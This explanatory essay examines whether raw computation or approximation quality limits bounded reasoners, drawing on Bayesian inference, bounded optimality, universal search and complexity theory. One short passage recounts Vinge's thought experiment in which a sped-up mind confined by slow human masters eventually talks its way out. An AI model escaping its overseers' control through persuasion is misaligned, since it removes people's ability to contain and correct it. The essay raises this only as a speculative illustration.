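# Whether approximation quality or raw computation limits intelligence when resources are bounded

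## What are the two claims, and what do their terms mean?

A reasoner has bounded resources when it must reach its conclusions with limited time, data and memory, as every person, animal and computer program must. Probability theory defines what a reasoner ought to conclude from its evidence, but following the theory exactly often takes more calculation than any machine can perform, so real reasoners approximate. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and economics disagree about what limits such a reasoner. One claim is that the limit is raw computation, the number of elementary operations available, which is speed multiplied by time. The rival claim is that the limit is approximation quality, meaning the quality of the reasoner's shortcuts and starting assumptions.

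### Bayes' rule and a sum that keeps doubling

Both claims start from Bayes' rule, the formula for changing one's mind in the light of data. The prior is the probability a reasoner gives each hypothesis before seeing the data at hand. The likelihood is the probability that a given hypothesis assigns to those data. The posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the data, is proportional to the product of the two:

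P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

where h is a hypothesis, d is the data, and P(d) adds up prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses, so that the posteriors sum to one.

Suppose that 1% of a clinic's patients have an infection, and that 90% of infected patients and 5% of uninfected patients have a fever. A patient comes in with a fever. Prior times likelihood is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for infection and 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 for no infection. The posterior probability of infection is therefore 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%, which takes only a few arithmetic steps to compute.

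The trouble is in the figure of 5%, which somebody had to supply. Patients without the infection run fevers for many other reasons, and the doctor cannot see which of those reasons are present. If there are n possible causes, each either on or off, the probability of the observation is a weighted sum over every combination c of them:

P(d) = Σ P(d | c) × P(c), with one term for each of the 2ⁿ combinations.

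Three causes give eight terms, and each further cause doubles the count. A computer that processes a billion terms a second handles 30 causes in about one second and 50 causes in about 13 days. A computer a million times faster handles 50 causes in about one second. The millionfold speed-up adds only 20 causes, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. In general, a speed-up by a factor of s adds log₂ s causes.

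The reasoner may know every cause and its exact strength and still lack the likelihood. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) makes the same point about an investor who knows exactly how a company produces its accounts.

This sum arises in practice in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 1999), which uses a diagnostic model of about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, meaning symptoms and test results. The diseases can combine in 2⁶⁰⁰ ways, about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, and the faster of the two computers above would need about 10¹⁶⁵ seconds to sum over them.

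Nobody does it that way, though, because the model's structure allows a faster exact method. The probability that a finding is absent is a simple product with one factor per disease, so absent findings add almost no computation. The probability that a finding is present is one minus such a product, and multiplying out m of those expressions gives 2ᵐ terms. The running time of an exact algorithm that uses this structure therefore doubles with each positive finding instead of with each disease. On the computers of the time, it could handle about 20 positive findings. The hard cases that Jaakkola and Jordan studied had a median of 36, and they estimated that solving one exactly would take 50 years on average.

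Once somebody had found the better algorithm for the same medical problem, a millionfold speed-up would cut its running time from fifty years to 26 minutes, even though that speed-up is useless against 2⁶⁰⁰.

Jaakkola and Jordan instead replaced the awkward expression for each positive finding with a simpler bound that splits up disease by disease, and tuned these bounds to be as tight as possible. On four cases small enough to solve exactly, the exact method took 27 seconds on average and a version of theirs took 0.11 seconds. The 20 most probable diseases were all among the first 23 on its list. On harder cases it took 0.29 seconds, and the top 20 were all among the first 30. A rival method based on random sampling ran for 8.83 seconds and needed the first 70 places to include them. No exact answers existed for the harder cases, so Jaakkola and Jordan used long sampling runs as the reference,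 and kept only the 24 of 48 cases in which those runs roughly agreed with their own method's bounds. That selection may make their method look better than it is.

A prior can save even more work than an algorithm. If a doctor assumes that no patient has more than three of the 600 diseases, about 36 million of the 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ combinations remain, and an ordinary computer can check them all. But the assumption has to be true, and the hard cases generally involved several diseases at once. Jaakkola and Jordan point out that an earlier search method of this kind had succeeded on patients with few diseases, whom the exact algorithm could already handle.

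### Three positions

The first claim is that raw computation limits intelligence. On this view, any competent method will do, and strong reasoners differ from weak ones in how many operations they can perform. The claim is most persuasive when it also counts the computation used to find the method, since a reasoner can use extra operations to look for better shortcuts.

The second position is that approximation quality limits intelligence. Approximation quality means how close a reasoner's answers come to the exact posterior for a given amount of raw computation. Those who hold this view usually add good priors, which are a separate requirement because a reasoner can compute a posterior perfectly from a bad prior and be confidently wrong. One argument for the position is that the computation needed for an exact answer doubles with every added cause, which outruns any speed-up anyone could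 build. Another is that some methods have systematic error, which remains however long they run. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum post about claims that a superintelligence could infer almost anything from almost no data, expresses the intuition that inferences "have to come from somewhere" and that a system has to build them one after another.

The third position is that approximation quality and raw computation can substitute for each other, at a measurable rate that depends on the task.

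Each position predicts something different when an experimenter holds one resource fixed and varies the other.

| Position | More operations, same method | Better method or prior, same operations |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computation is the limit | Performance keeps climbing | Performance barely moves |
| Approximation quality is the limit | Performance soon levels off | Performance climbs |
| The two trade | Performance climbs, at a pace that differs between tasks | Performance climbs, and some speed-up would have bought the same gain |

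Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, supply a way to put a number on the trade. Write V(l, M) for the average score of a program l running on a machine M over some set of tasks, and kM for the same machine made k times faster. Their test asks whether there is a constant k such that

V(l, kM) ≥ V(l′, M) for every rival program l′.

If such a k exists, the program is "basically along the right lines" and only needs faster hardware. They proposed this as a standard for judging programs, but k also measures how much extra speed is needed to make up for a weaker method. The first position is right about those tasks if k is small, and the second is right if k is enormous or if no k is large enough.

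In the sum over unseen causes, the rate varies widely within one family of problems. A brute-force program adds up all 2ⁿ terms for n causes, while a method that exploits some structure needs one step per cause. With 20 causes, the brute-force program must run about 52,000 times faster to finish in the same time. The factor is 36 million with 30 causes and 27 billion with 40. Each problem therefore has its own k, but no single k covers the whole family.

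In other settings the rate is mild. Russell and Subramanian consider a program whose deadline is not known in advance. It can run a procedure with a time limit of one unit, then two, then four, and so on, keeping the best answer so far. If the deadline turns out to be T, the first limit that reaches T is less than 2T. All the limits up to and including that one add up to less than twice that limit, so the program needs less than 4T in total. On a machine four times as fast, it matches a program designed for that exact deadline, so faster hardware can make up for not knowing the deadline.

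Their worked examples include evidence for both sides. In one, three decision procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a deadline of 4 seconds, only the first can finish, so no choice among the three could score above 0.2. On a machine twice as fast, the third finishes in 3.5 seconds and raises the score to 0.7. Another example models an automatic mail sorter that reads postcodes with neural networks and must decide before the next letter arrives at an unpredictable moment. Running a quick network followed by slower ones beat the best single network by about 7% at the most favourable arrival rate, because the quick network's answer was available when the next letter came early. The gain is modest and comes from an assumed accuracy curve, not a working sorter, but it is a clear example of a better method improving results with the same amount of computation.

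### Two definitions of intelligence

Part of the disagreement is about the word. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn that into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the environment's description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. Simpler environments therefore count for more. The formula does not include the number of operations the agent uses, and the agent can take as long as it needs on each turn. Legg and Hutter considered definitions that mention limited resources and judged the addition "either superfluous, or wrong", because in their view only good performance across many environments matters.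 AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment, gets the highest score, but no physical machine could run it. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that one cannot apply the measure directly to real agents.

The definition nonetheless includes a prior, because the weights 2^(−K) favor simple worlds. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. Different weights could change how the same agents rank.

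In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Of two systems with the same built-in knowledge and the same practice, the one that ends up with more skill is the more intelligent. In his view, skill alone proves little, since a designer can produce any amount of it with enough data or built-in knowledge. One of the two speakers in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence.

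Chollet's definition counts knowledge and experience as resources, but not operations. A system that needs a thousand times more computation to learn the same skill from the same examples does not obviously score any lower. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) instead divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of its program and stored data. A giant table of ready-made answers scores close to zero on this measure, which leaves out both working memory and time. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes a definition that does include time, Ray Kurzweil's, which describes intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

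Suppose two machines run the same program, but one is a million times faster. If the program runs for a fixed number of seconds before each move and performs better with more computation, the faster machine is more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition. By Kurzweil's definition, the two may well be equally intelligent, because they use their resources equally well. No experiment could settle which definition is right. The three positions predict how performance on a stated task changes with the number of operations and the method, and experiments can test those predictions.

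### Where the question came from

Economists had assumed that agents always find the best option. In 1955, Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, proposed a theory of choice that accounted for the reasoner's limits. His bounded rationality described agents who lack the information and calculating power to find the best option, and who settle for the first option that meets a preset standard. Russell and Subramanian observe that this described many real decision-makers well but gave no general account of how a limited agent ought to be built.

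The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. But deciding how much to deliberate also takes deliberation, and may require more effort than solving the original problem.

Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, defined the resource fraction as the computation spent divided by the computation a complete analysis would need, and asked which method is most valuable at each fraction. In his example, a program must estimate the probability of some condition in an intensive care patient who has trouble breathing. A simplified model gives a rough answer early, while random sampling gains precision slowly but eventually becomes more precise. Sampling is the better choice when there is enough time. If the patient suddenly gets worse and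 delay becomes more harmful, the simplified model becomes the better choice. Horvitz illustrated this with hypothetical curves, not measurements, but the example still makes it hard to rank methods without specifying how much time is available.

He also asked that a system choose the most valuable strategy available to it, and called this property bounded optimality. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian gave the term a stricter meaning, under which a bounded-optimal agent runs the best program for its environment that its machine can run. Choosing among whole programs also avoids Good's difficulty, because the designer does the demanding reasoning once, in advance.

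Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Computational rationality*, grouped this work with psychology and neuroscience under one heading. Further computation improves a decision less and less, while the harm from delay keeps growing, so there is a best moment to stop and act, which comes earlier when computation takes more resources. They proposed that some well-known errors of human judgement could result from a brain using limited resources well, and Griffiths (2020) later derived features of human intelligence from limits on time, computation and communication. Recent work tries to locate the stopping point exactly. For one narrow class of statistical problems, in which the reasoner is unsure how precise its evidence is, a theorem in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) gives a threshold for that uncertainty. The reasoner should finish the calculation if its uncertainty is below the threshold,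 and does better to stop early if it is above.

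## Can enough speed make up for a poor way of thinking?

One way to separate raw computation from approximation quality is to imagine a mind running a thousand or a million times faster without changing how it thinks. Philosophers, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have argued for decades about how much that would achieve, and a theorem from 1973 gives part of the answer.

### Faster minds and better minds

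In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could far exceed a human one, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that share the work. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. The first two add raw computation, while the third changes the method. Bostrom expects digital minds to be very fast, since electronic components work about ten million times faster than neurons.

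The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already made a similar distinction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human's that merely thinks faster. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner has about 19,000 years to plan for every week the masters experience, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually talk his way out.

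Vinge then imagined speeding up a dog's mind and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He evidently thought not, though he allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. The prisoner already has a way of thinking that suits the problem and lacks only time, but the dog has no such method, so on Vinge's view extra time would only give it more of the thoughts dogs already have.

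Human history is harder to classify. The oldest known lens, from the Assyrian palace of Nimrud, is about 2,700 years old, and people first saw cells through a microscope in 1665. If history had run 1,000 times faster, the interval would have lasted less than two and a half years. People got from the lens to the cell with much the same brains, so time made up for slow progress. But they also changed their methods. *Think Twice* (2013), an essay defending very fast machine science, credits the scientific method with making each new piece of knowledge more useful than before. A defender of raw computation can reply that all that thinking produced the scientific method, though a sceptic can point out that dogs have lived alongside people for more than ten thousand years without producing anything like it.

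A better method can also look like extra speed. Vinge observed that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, because they can try things out in their heads instead of waiting for unsuccessful variants to die.

Bostrom grants that the three forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, but argues that each could eventually bring about the others. A fast mind of human quality, for example, could spend centuries of its own time designing a better mind. That seems plausible for a mind that can already do the research, but the argument doesn't extend to a sped-up dog, which can't.

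More minds are not always as useful as faster ones. *Superintelligence 5* points out that one person working at ten times the speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. In the discussion below the guide, a commenter reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists had probably risen by about as much. On those figures, thousands of times more scientists made no more major discoveries per year. The commenter blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and a physicist among them said that each of his experiments on graphene had to be far more complicated than the last. Nobody in the exchange had data to decide between these explanations,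 and the counts depend on which advances somebody chose to list as significant.

### Thought moves faster than experiments

Faster thinking doesn't speed up the experiments needed to understand the world. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this objection in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his site The Technium, named after his term for the belief that enough clever thought will solve any problem. No amount of reading and reflection, he argues, would reveal how cells age, because the existing data don't contain the answer and the experiments that could supply it take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell quickly, but somebody still has to test the simulation against real cells, and the speed of the cells' own processes limits how fast that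 can be done. Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would accelerate science, but denies that great discoveries would follow within hours or days of its arrival.

Suppose a research project takes ten years, four of them spent thinking and six spent waiting for experiments. Researchers who think 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about a day and a half, but they would still have to wait six years for the experiments, no matter how much faster they thought.

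Bostrom (2009) takes nearly the opposite view in *Superintelligence*, a short answer to the question of what will change everything. He calls human brain power arguably the chief factor limiting how fast civilisation develops. The two positions differ over how much of those six years is unavoidable, and *Think Twice* attacks Kelly on the same point.

Part of the reply is that experiments can speed up too. A machine could run them faster and more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones. The essay cites the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all arrived within about six years. Its guess, which it calls subjective, is that innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war.

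A better mind also needs less data. It might learn from ten experiments what a lesser mind would need a thousand to learn. According to *Think Twice*, the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet nobody is known to have flown one until 1783. The essay also describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits of information.

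The Napoleon example shows how much a prior can do with little data, but it is poor evidence that anyone could work out an unfamiliar fact from 168 bits. The participants already knew from many other pictures what Napoleon looked like, and picking one face out of a thousand familiar ones takes only about 10 bits. The balloon is better evidence, because what was missing does seem to have been an idea. But it shows that good ideas matter, so this half of the reply defends better minds and doesn't answer Kelly's point about minds that are merely faster.

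### Can a slow machine run a better mind's program?

One argument is that fast minds and good minds are the same thing. In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, following fixed rules. With the right program on its tape, such a machine can compute anything that any computer can. A person with enough paper and patience can do the same by hand. If a better mind's thinking is a kind of computation, a worse mind could carry out the same computation by hand and reach the same conclusions. It would only take longer, and enough extra speed would make up for that.

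In *Genius dogs*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) extended the argument to poodles, jokingly but with a serious point. He imagined training twenty poodles to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, so that each could perform the basic steps of a Turing machine, then copying their brains into an enormous computer and running them very fast. The instructions would be on the tape, so the dogs needn't remember anything. Because bored dogs make mistakes, the majority's answer would count at every step, and each dissenter would get a virtual electric shock. The tape could hold a general algorithm for intelligence or a simulation of a human genius's brain, and in either case the system would perform at the level of a genius.

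The argument holds only if there is enough memory and no deadline. The person needs scrap paper and the dogs need their tape to store intermediate results. To see why time matters, suppose, for illustration, that one second of the genius's thought takes 10¹⁵ elementary steps and that a dog performs one step per second. The dog then needs 32 million years for each second of thought. If it ran ten million times faster, which is the advantage Bostrom gives electronic components over neurons, it would still need about three years. The majority vote also can't correct a mistake that most of the dogs share, though it does correct the mistakes of individual dogs.

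The largest assumption in the dog example is that somebody knows which program to put on the tape. The dogs only carry out the program's steps, and all the intelligence is in the program. Anyone who has the program already has the better way of thinking, so the example shows that speed can substitute for a better machine. It would show that speed can also substitute for a better method only if the fast machine found the program by itself.

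### Trying every program

In principle, enough speed can make up for a poor way of thinking. Universal search, for example, tries all programs, giving shorter ones more time, until one produces an answer that passes a check. Leonid Levin described it in 1973, and Ray Solomonoff later worked out its implications for machine learning. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025), a theoretical paper, builds on the work of both.

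The search needs a verifier, a procedure that reliably tells whether a proposed answer is correct. It also needs a language in which every program is a string of bits and no program is the beginning of another. One version works in rounds:

1. In round r, take every program of at most r bits. Run a program of length l for 2^(r − l) steps.
2. Whenever a program produces an answer, pass the answer to the verifier, and stop if it is correct.
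3. If no answer passes, go on to round r + 1, which doubles every program's allowance.

In round 12, for example, a 3-bit program gets 512 steps and a 10-bit program gets 4. Because of how the language works, the allowances in round r total at most 2^r steps, even though the number of programs keeps growing.

Now suppose that some program A solves the problem. Its description length is l(A) bits, and it takes T_A steps, including the check. Universal search succeeds at the latest in the first round that gives A enough time, which is the first round with 2^r at least as large as 2^l(A) × T_A. As with the program that did not know its deadline, the doubling wastes at most a factor of four. Leaving out that small constant, the total time T_U on a problem x is

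T_U(x) ≤ 2^l(A) × T_A(x).

The searcher doesn't need to know that A exists. The factor 2^l(A) depends only on the solver, so it doesn't change with the size of the problem. Universal search therefore passes Russell and Subramanian's test of a constant speed-up against any given rival, on every task with a verifier. Achille and Soatto also prove that no universal solver can beat another by more than a constant factor, which is strong theoretical support for the view that any competent method is good enough.

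The trouble is the size of the constant. Suppose that A takes one second to solve the problem.

| Description length of A | Factor | Time for universal search | Time on a machine a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 10⁶ | 12 days | 1 second |
| 40 bits | about 10¹² | 35,000 years | 13 days |
| 60 bits | about 10¹⁸ | 37 billion years | 37,000 years |
| 100 bits | about 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² years | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

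The millionfold speed-up lets a blind search reach programs only 20 bits longer, just as it allowed only 20 extra causes in the sum over unseen causes. Even a 100-bit program is very short, about the length of a dozen characters of ordinary text. Bostrom guessed that a general algorithm for intelligence might be simple enough for a person to memorise. Even if he was right, a program that compresses to 1,000 bits is easier to memorise than a long poem, and a blind search for it would multiply the running time by about 10³⁰¹. Soatto, in *Intelligence isn’t about parameter count. It’s about time*, a plain-language account from 2026, says that universal search is not viable in practice.

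### How experience saves time

Solomonoff saw that the factor 2^l(A) can shrink, because the description length l(A) depends on the language, and experience can improve the language. For example, a programmer who keeps writing out the same long procedure eventually gives it a name, which shortens every later program that uses it. If experience shortens a solver's description from 100 bits to 40, the factor falls from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹², and the search runs about 10¹⁸ times faster on the same hardware.

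In the general version that Achille and Soatto prove, the searcher begins with a probability for each program, and the slowdown factor is one divided by the probability it gave to A, apart from a constant for the work of simulating A. A prior of one in a trillion for the right program therefore means a slowdown of a trillion. This makes the third position exact for search problems, because one bit of better prior knowledge has the same effect as doubling the speed. Tasks differ in how many bits experience can supply.

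Achille and Soatto wanted to apply this to large language models, AI systems that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Because such a system guesses, its running time is hard to define. Suppose a password has 20 bits, which gives about a million possibilities. One program tries them all. Another guesses the first 10 bits and tries the 1,024 ways of completing them. The second program finishes about a thousand times sooner, but only one run in 1,024 finds the password. Achille and Soatto therefore divide the length of each successful run by its probability and call the smallest result the proper time. By this measure the two programs are equally fast. A suitable search that explores several lines of thought at once, and can look up the system's probabilities, finds the solution within about twice the proper time.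 Drawing one complete attempt after another can take far longer, because a few attempts may run almost forever.

Write h for the successful run, D for the past data, l(h) for the description length of h before the system has seen the data, and l(h | D) for its description length afterwards. Their central result is

log₂ (speed-up) = l(h) − l(h | D) = I(h : D).

I(h : D) is the information shared by the data and the solution. Sixty shared bits make the search 2⁶⁰ times faster, as in the example above. Similarly, a hint with ten useful bits would cut a three-hour search to about ten seconds. A complete plan removes the need to search, leaving only the time it takes to carry out the plan. No amount of data unrelated to the solution speeds up the search.

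According to the paper, the proof takes a line of simple algebra once proper time is defined, so the result is secure, but much of its content lies in the definition. The theorem also covers only the time spent finding the solution and treats the solution's length as fixed, although Achille and Soatto note that a system could also learn to skip steps. Soatto acknowledges that nobody can compute the shared information for realistic data in the theorem's ideal form, where description lengths refer to the shortest possible programs. The theorem explains why experience saves time, but engineers cannot use it to predict how much time a given set of data will save.

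### How much there is to learn

Achille and Soatto next ask how large the saving can get. Suppose that one source produces both the past data and the new task, each drawn independently. The data can then help with the task only through what they reveal about the source. The shared information therefore can't exceed K(q), the description length of the source q:

log₂ (speed-up) ≤ K(q).

If 30 bits describe the source completely, data from it can speed up the search by at most a factor of about a billion, however much data there is. The theorem states this limit as an equality, but the derivation supports only an upper limit.

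The result implies, surprisingly, that experience helps least in a simple world, because an untrained searcher could find a simple source for itself. Searching for a 30-bit description multiplies the time by about a billion, so being told the description speeds up the work by at most that factor. In the extreme case, tasks come from the universal prior, which can be defined in a few lines and gives strings the same 2^(−K) weights that Legg and Hutter gave environments. Achille and Soatto show that past solutions drawn from this prior almost never share much information with a new one, so there is almost nothing to learn from them. Solomonoff used the same prior to predict data, where simplicity has a different and much more helpful effect.

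For learning to keep paying off, the source must have no finite description. Human language may behave like that. Hilberg's law, a conjecture about text named after the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg, holds that two neighbouring passages of n tokens share an amount of information that grows in proportion to n^β, for some β between 0 and 1. Achille and Soatto cite an estimate of about 0.8 for natural language. They extend the conjecture to passages of different lengths and derive a scaling law. For a solution of T tokens and a much larger training set of n tokens,

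log₂ (speed-up) ≈ T^β − βT / n^(1−β).

If β = 0.8 and a solution is 10,000 tokens long, the first term, which is the ceiling, is about 1,585 bits. With 100,000 training tokens, the second term is 800 bits, which leaves a gain of about 785. With ten billion training tokens, the second term falls to 80 bits and the gain rises to about 1,505. So the first 100,000 tokens supply about half of the possible gain, and a hundred thousand times more data supply most of the rest. The later bits are still valuable because each one doubles the speed. The ceiling also rises with T, so long, difficult solutions benefit most from experience.

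The law has been proved only for data that obey the extended conjecture. Achille and Soatto show that such data can exist by describing an imaginary source, which they call quite artificial. It has an endless list of yes-or-no facts, a few of which come up constantly and most of which hardly ever do. A reader who has met a fact once never has to guess it again. It is a further assumption that solutions to hard problems share information with training data in the way that neighbouring passages of text do.

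Achille and Soatto also make a slip in their practical advice. Their rule is that the number of training tokens, n, should grow as L^(1/(1−β)), where L is the length of the longest solution expected. With β = 0.8 the exponent is 5, but they use 1.25 and conclude that solutions of 10,000 tokens call for about 100,000 training tokens. Their own rule would give about 10²⁰. They do say that their figure is a clear underestimate for a model trained from scratch, partly because a real system must see a fact several times before learning that it is useful.

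The paper presents the scaling law as a theoretical justification for the smooth curves that other researchers had found when they plotted reasoning models' performance against computation. But it contains no experiments and doesn't fit the formula to any of those curves, and many theories could predict a smooth curve of roughly the right shape.

### When a machine has no need to learn

The same equation implies that a system with more computing time needs less information from past data. Suppose that an untrained system needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps to find a solution. To answer within 2⁴⁰ steps, it needs at least 60 bits of useful information from past data. If it may take 2⁸⁰ steps, 20 bits are enough, and if it may take 2¹⁰⁰, it needs none. Achille and Soatto call a system in this last condition a savant, because it solves every problem by brute force without understanding any of them. Their example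 is chess, where a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation, without having studied a single game.

Their remedy is to penalize time during training by subtracting from the system's reward an amount that grows with the logarithm of its proper time. They argue that this would make the system learn more from its data as well as answer sooner. They also want researchers to measure intelligence by success per unit of time or computation, which is closer to Kurzweil's definition than to Legg and Hutter's.

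The mathematical part of this is sound, since a system with a verifier and unlimited computation doesn't need to learn. Soatto makes a much stronger claim when he writes that AI models become less insightful as they grow larger. His evidence for a decline is a curve that he labels a simplified illustration, and it comes from the theory, not from measurements of any model. A system that no longer needs to learn something may learn it anyway, since training rewards whatever works and brute force is seldom the easiest method to find. The savant also seems a long way off for hard problems. A thousandfold increase in the time allowed replaces only 10 bits of learning, so a problem that requires 60 bits today would still require 50 afterwards. For problems with very short solutions, the point could come much sooner. Soatto also claims that penalizing time will at some stage improve a model's absolute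 performance on new tasks, but he describes this as a prediction of the theory.

### Where the answers cannot be checked

All these results about search depend on having a verifier. Achille and Soatto give examples of tasks that have one: writing code that must pass a set of tests, proving a theorem with a proof checker, or finding the protein shape that minimises a known energy function. They describe the restriction as "admittedly narrow", because most real problems also require a reasoner to use data to reduce its uncertainty, and their theory doesn't cover problems that combine this with search.

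Much of the reasoning that Bayes' rule describes falls outside the restriction. A doctor who estimates a 15% probability of infection has no quick way to confirm that 15% is the right posterior. Whether or not the patient turns out to be infected, the outcome would not show that the figure was wrong. There is also, in general, no known way to check a proposed value for the sum over 2⁵⁰ combinations of causes without doing about as much work as computing it. A fast machine that tries every program would therefore produce many candidate answers, with no way to identify the right one.

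Kelly's scientific problems do have a verifier, but it is an experiment. Suppose a drug search has to test 2⁴⁰ candidates and each test takes a day. Testing them one at a time would take about three billion years, and thinking faster would not shorten the tests. Twenty bits of background knowledge would cut the time to about 2,900 years. A million laboratories testing different candidates in parallel could then finish in about a day.

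## Why are likelihoods hard to compute, and does accepting an approximation make them easy?

Sometimes a reasoner lacks a likelihood because nobody has collected the necessary data. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a patient who takes five tests for one disease, some of which come up positive. If the tests' errors are unrelated, the patient can multiply five numbers. But a false positive on one test may make a false positive on another more likely, and the patient may have no data on how the errors are correlated. In other cases the reasoner knows exactly how the data were generated but can't compute their probability because the calculation takes too long.

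### Why a perfect simulator is not enough

Liu mentions a regulator who receives the result of a drug's safety test. Suppose that the regulator has a complete computer model of the trial, including the patients' reactions and the laboratory's procedures. The model takes a hypothesis, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and a string of r random coin flips, and produces a test report. One simulated report might take a fraction of a second. The likelihood of the report that actually arrived is

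P(report | hypothesis) = (number of strings of flips that produce that report) / 2^r.

A simulation uses one string of flips, while the likelihood depends on all of them. With 100 flips there are about 10³⁰ strings.

The regulator could run the model many times under each hypothesis and count how often the report it received appears. That works well if only ten reports are possible. If a report is a detailed record of 60 bits, there are about 10¹⁸ possible reports, and the one that arrived may not appear even once in a billion runs. The count would then be zero under both "safe" and "unsafe", and the regulator couldn't use it to compare them.

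Statisticians often face likelihoods that are hard to compute. *Approximating Bayes in the 21st Century* (2021) lists three obstacles that approximate methods are meant to overcome: a likelihood that nobody can evaluate, many unknown quantities, and a very large dataset.

### Classes of difficulty

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. They sort yes-or-no problems into classes, five of which matter here:

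- P contains the problems that a fast algorithm can solve.
- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a fast algorithm can check, such as satisfiability, which asks whether any setting of a logical formula's variables makes the formula true.
- PP contains problems that amount to asking whether more than half of a huge number of possibilities have some property, such as majority satisfiability, which asks whether more than half of the settings make a formula true.
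- BPP contains the problems that a fast algorithm can solve with the help of random choices, giving the right answer at least two-thirds of the time on every input.
- SZK, short for statistical zero knowledge, contains problems that are no harder than telling whether two simulators produce similar or very different ranges of outputs.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

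### Guaranteed approximations in Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network, such as the medical model of 600 diseases, is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, plus a table for each variable that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is because a network can represent any logical formula. Each variable of the formula becomes a fair coin flip, each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a node, and the last node is true exactly when the formula is. The probability that the last node is true is therefore the fraction of settings that satisfy the formula, which is above zero only if the formula has a solution.

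Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating likelihoods with a guaranteed error bound is NP-hard too. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5, but guaranteeing any smaller bound, even 0.49, is NP-hard.

To see why, take a formula with 100 variables and suppose that a fast method always comes within 0.49 of the right probability:

1. Enter "the formula is true" as evidence in the network, and ask for the probability that the first variable is true.
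2. If the estimate is above 0.5, the real probability can't be zero, so some solution has the first variable true. Fix it as true.
3. Otherwise the real probability can't be one, so some solution has the first variable false. Fix it as false.
4. Do the same for each remaining variable, then check whether the resulting setting satisfies the formula.

If the formula has a solution, this procedure finds one. If it has none, the evidence is impossible and the estimates are meaningless, but the final check fails, which shows that there is no solution. The procedure needs only a hundred rough estimates instead of a search through 10³⁰ settings. Allowing the approximation to use random choices doesn't make it easy either, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly.

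Estimating a likelihood to within some percentage of the right answer is no easier. Such an estimate is zero exactly when the probability is zero, so it shows whether the formula has a solution. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, found that approximate counting is intractable even for several kinds of formula whose solutions are easy to find. For example, if every requirement in a long list has the form "x or y", making every variable true meets them all, but counting the ways to meet them is hard, even approximately. A likelihood is a count of this kind, so a reasoner who excels at finding solutions may still be poor at judging probabilities.

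Practitioners have tried several weaker guarantees, but Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi argue in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (2019) that most of the popular ones bring no real gain in efficiency. The one kind that provably makes counting easier requires the answer to be within a given factor of the true count, with high probability, and even that needs a hypothetical device that answers NP questions in a single step.

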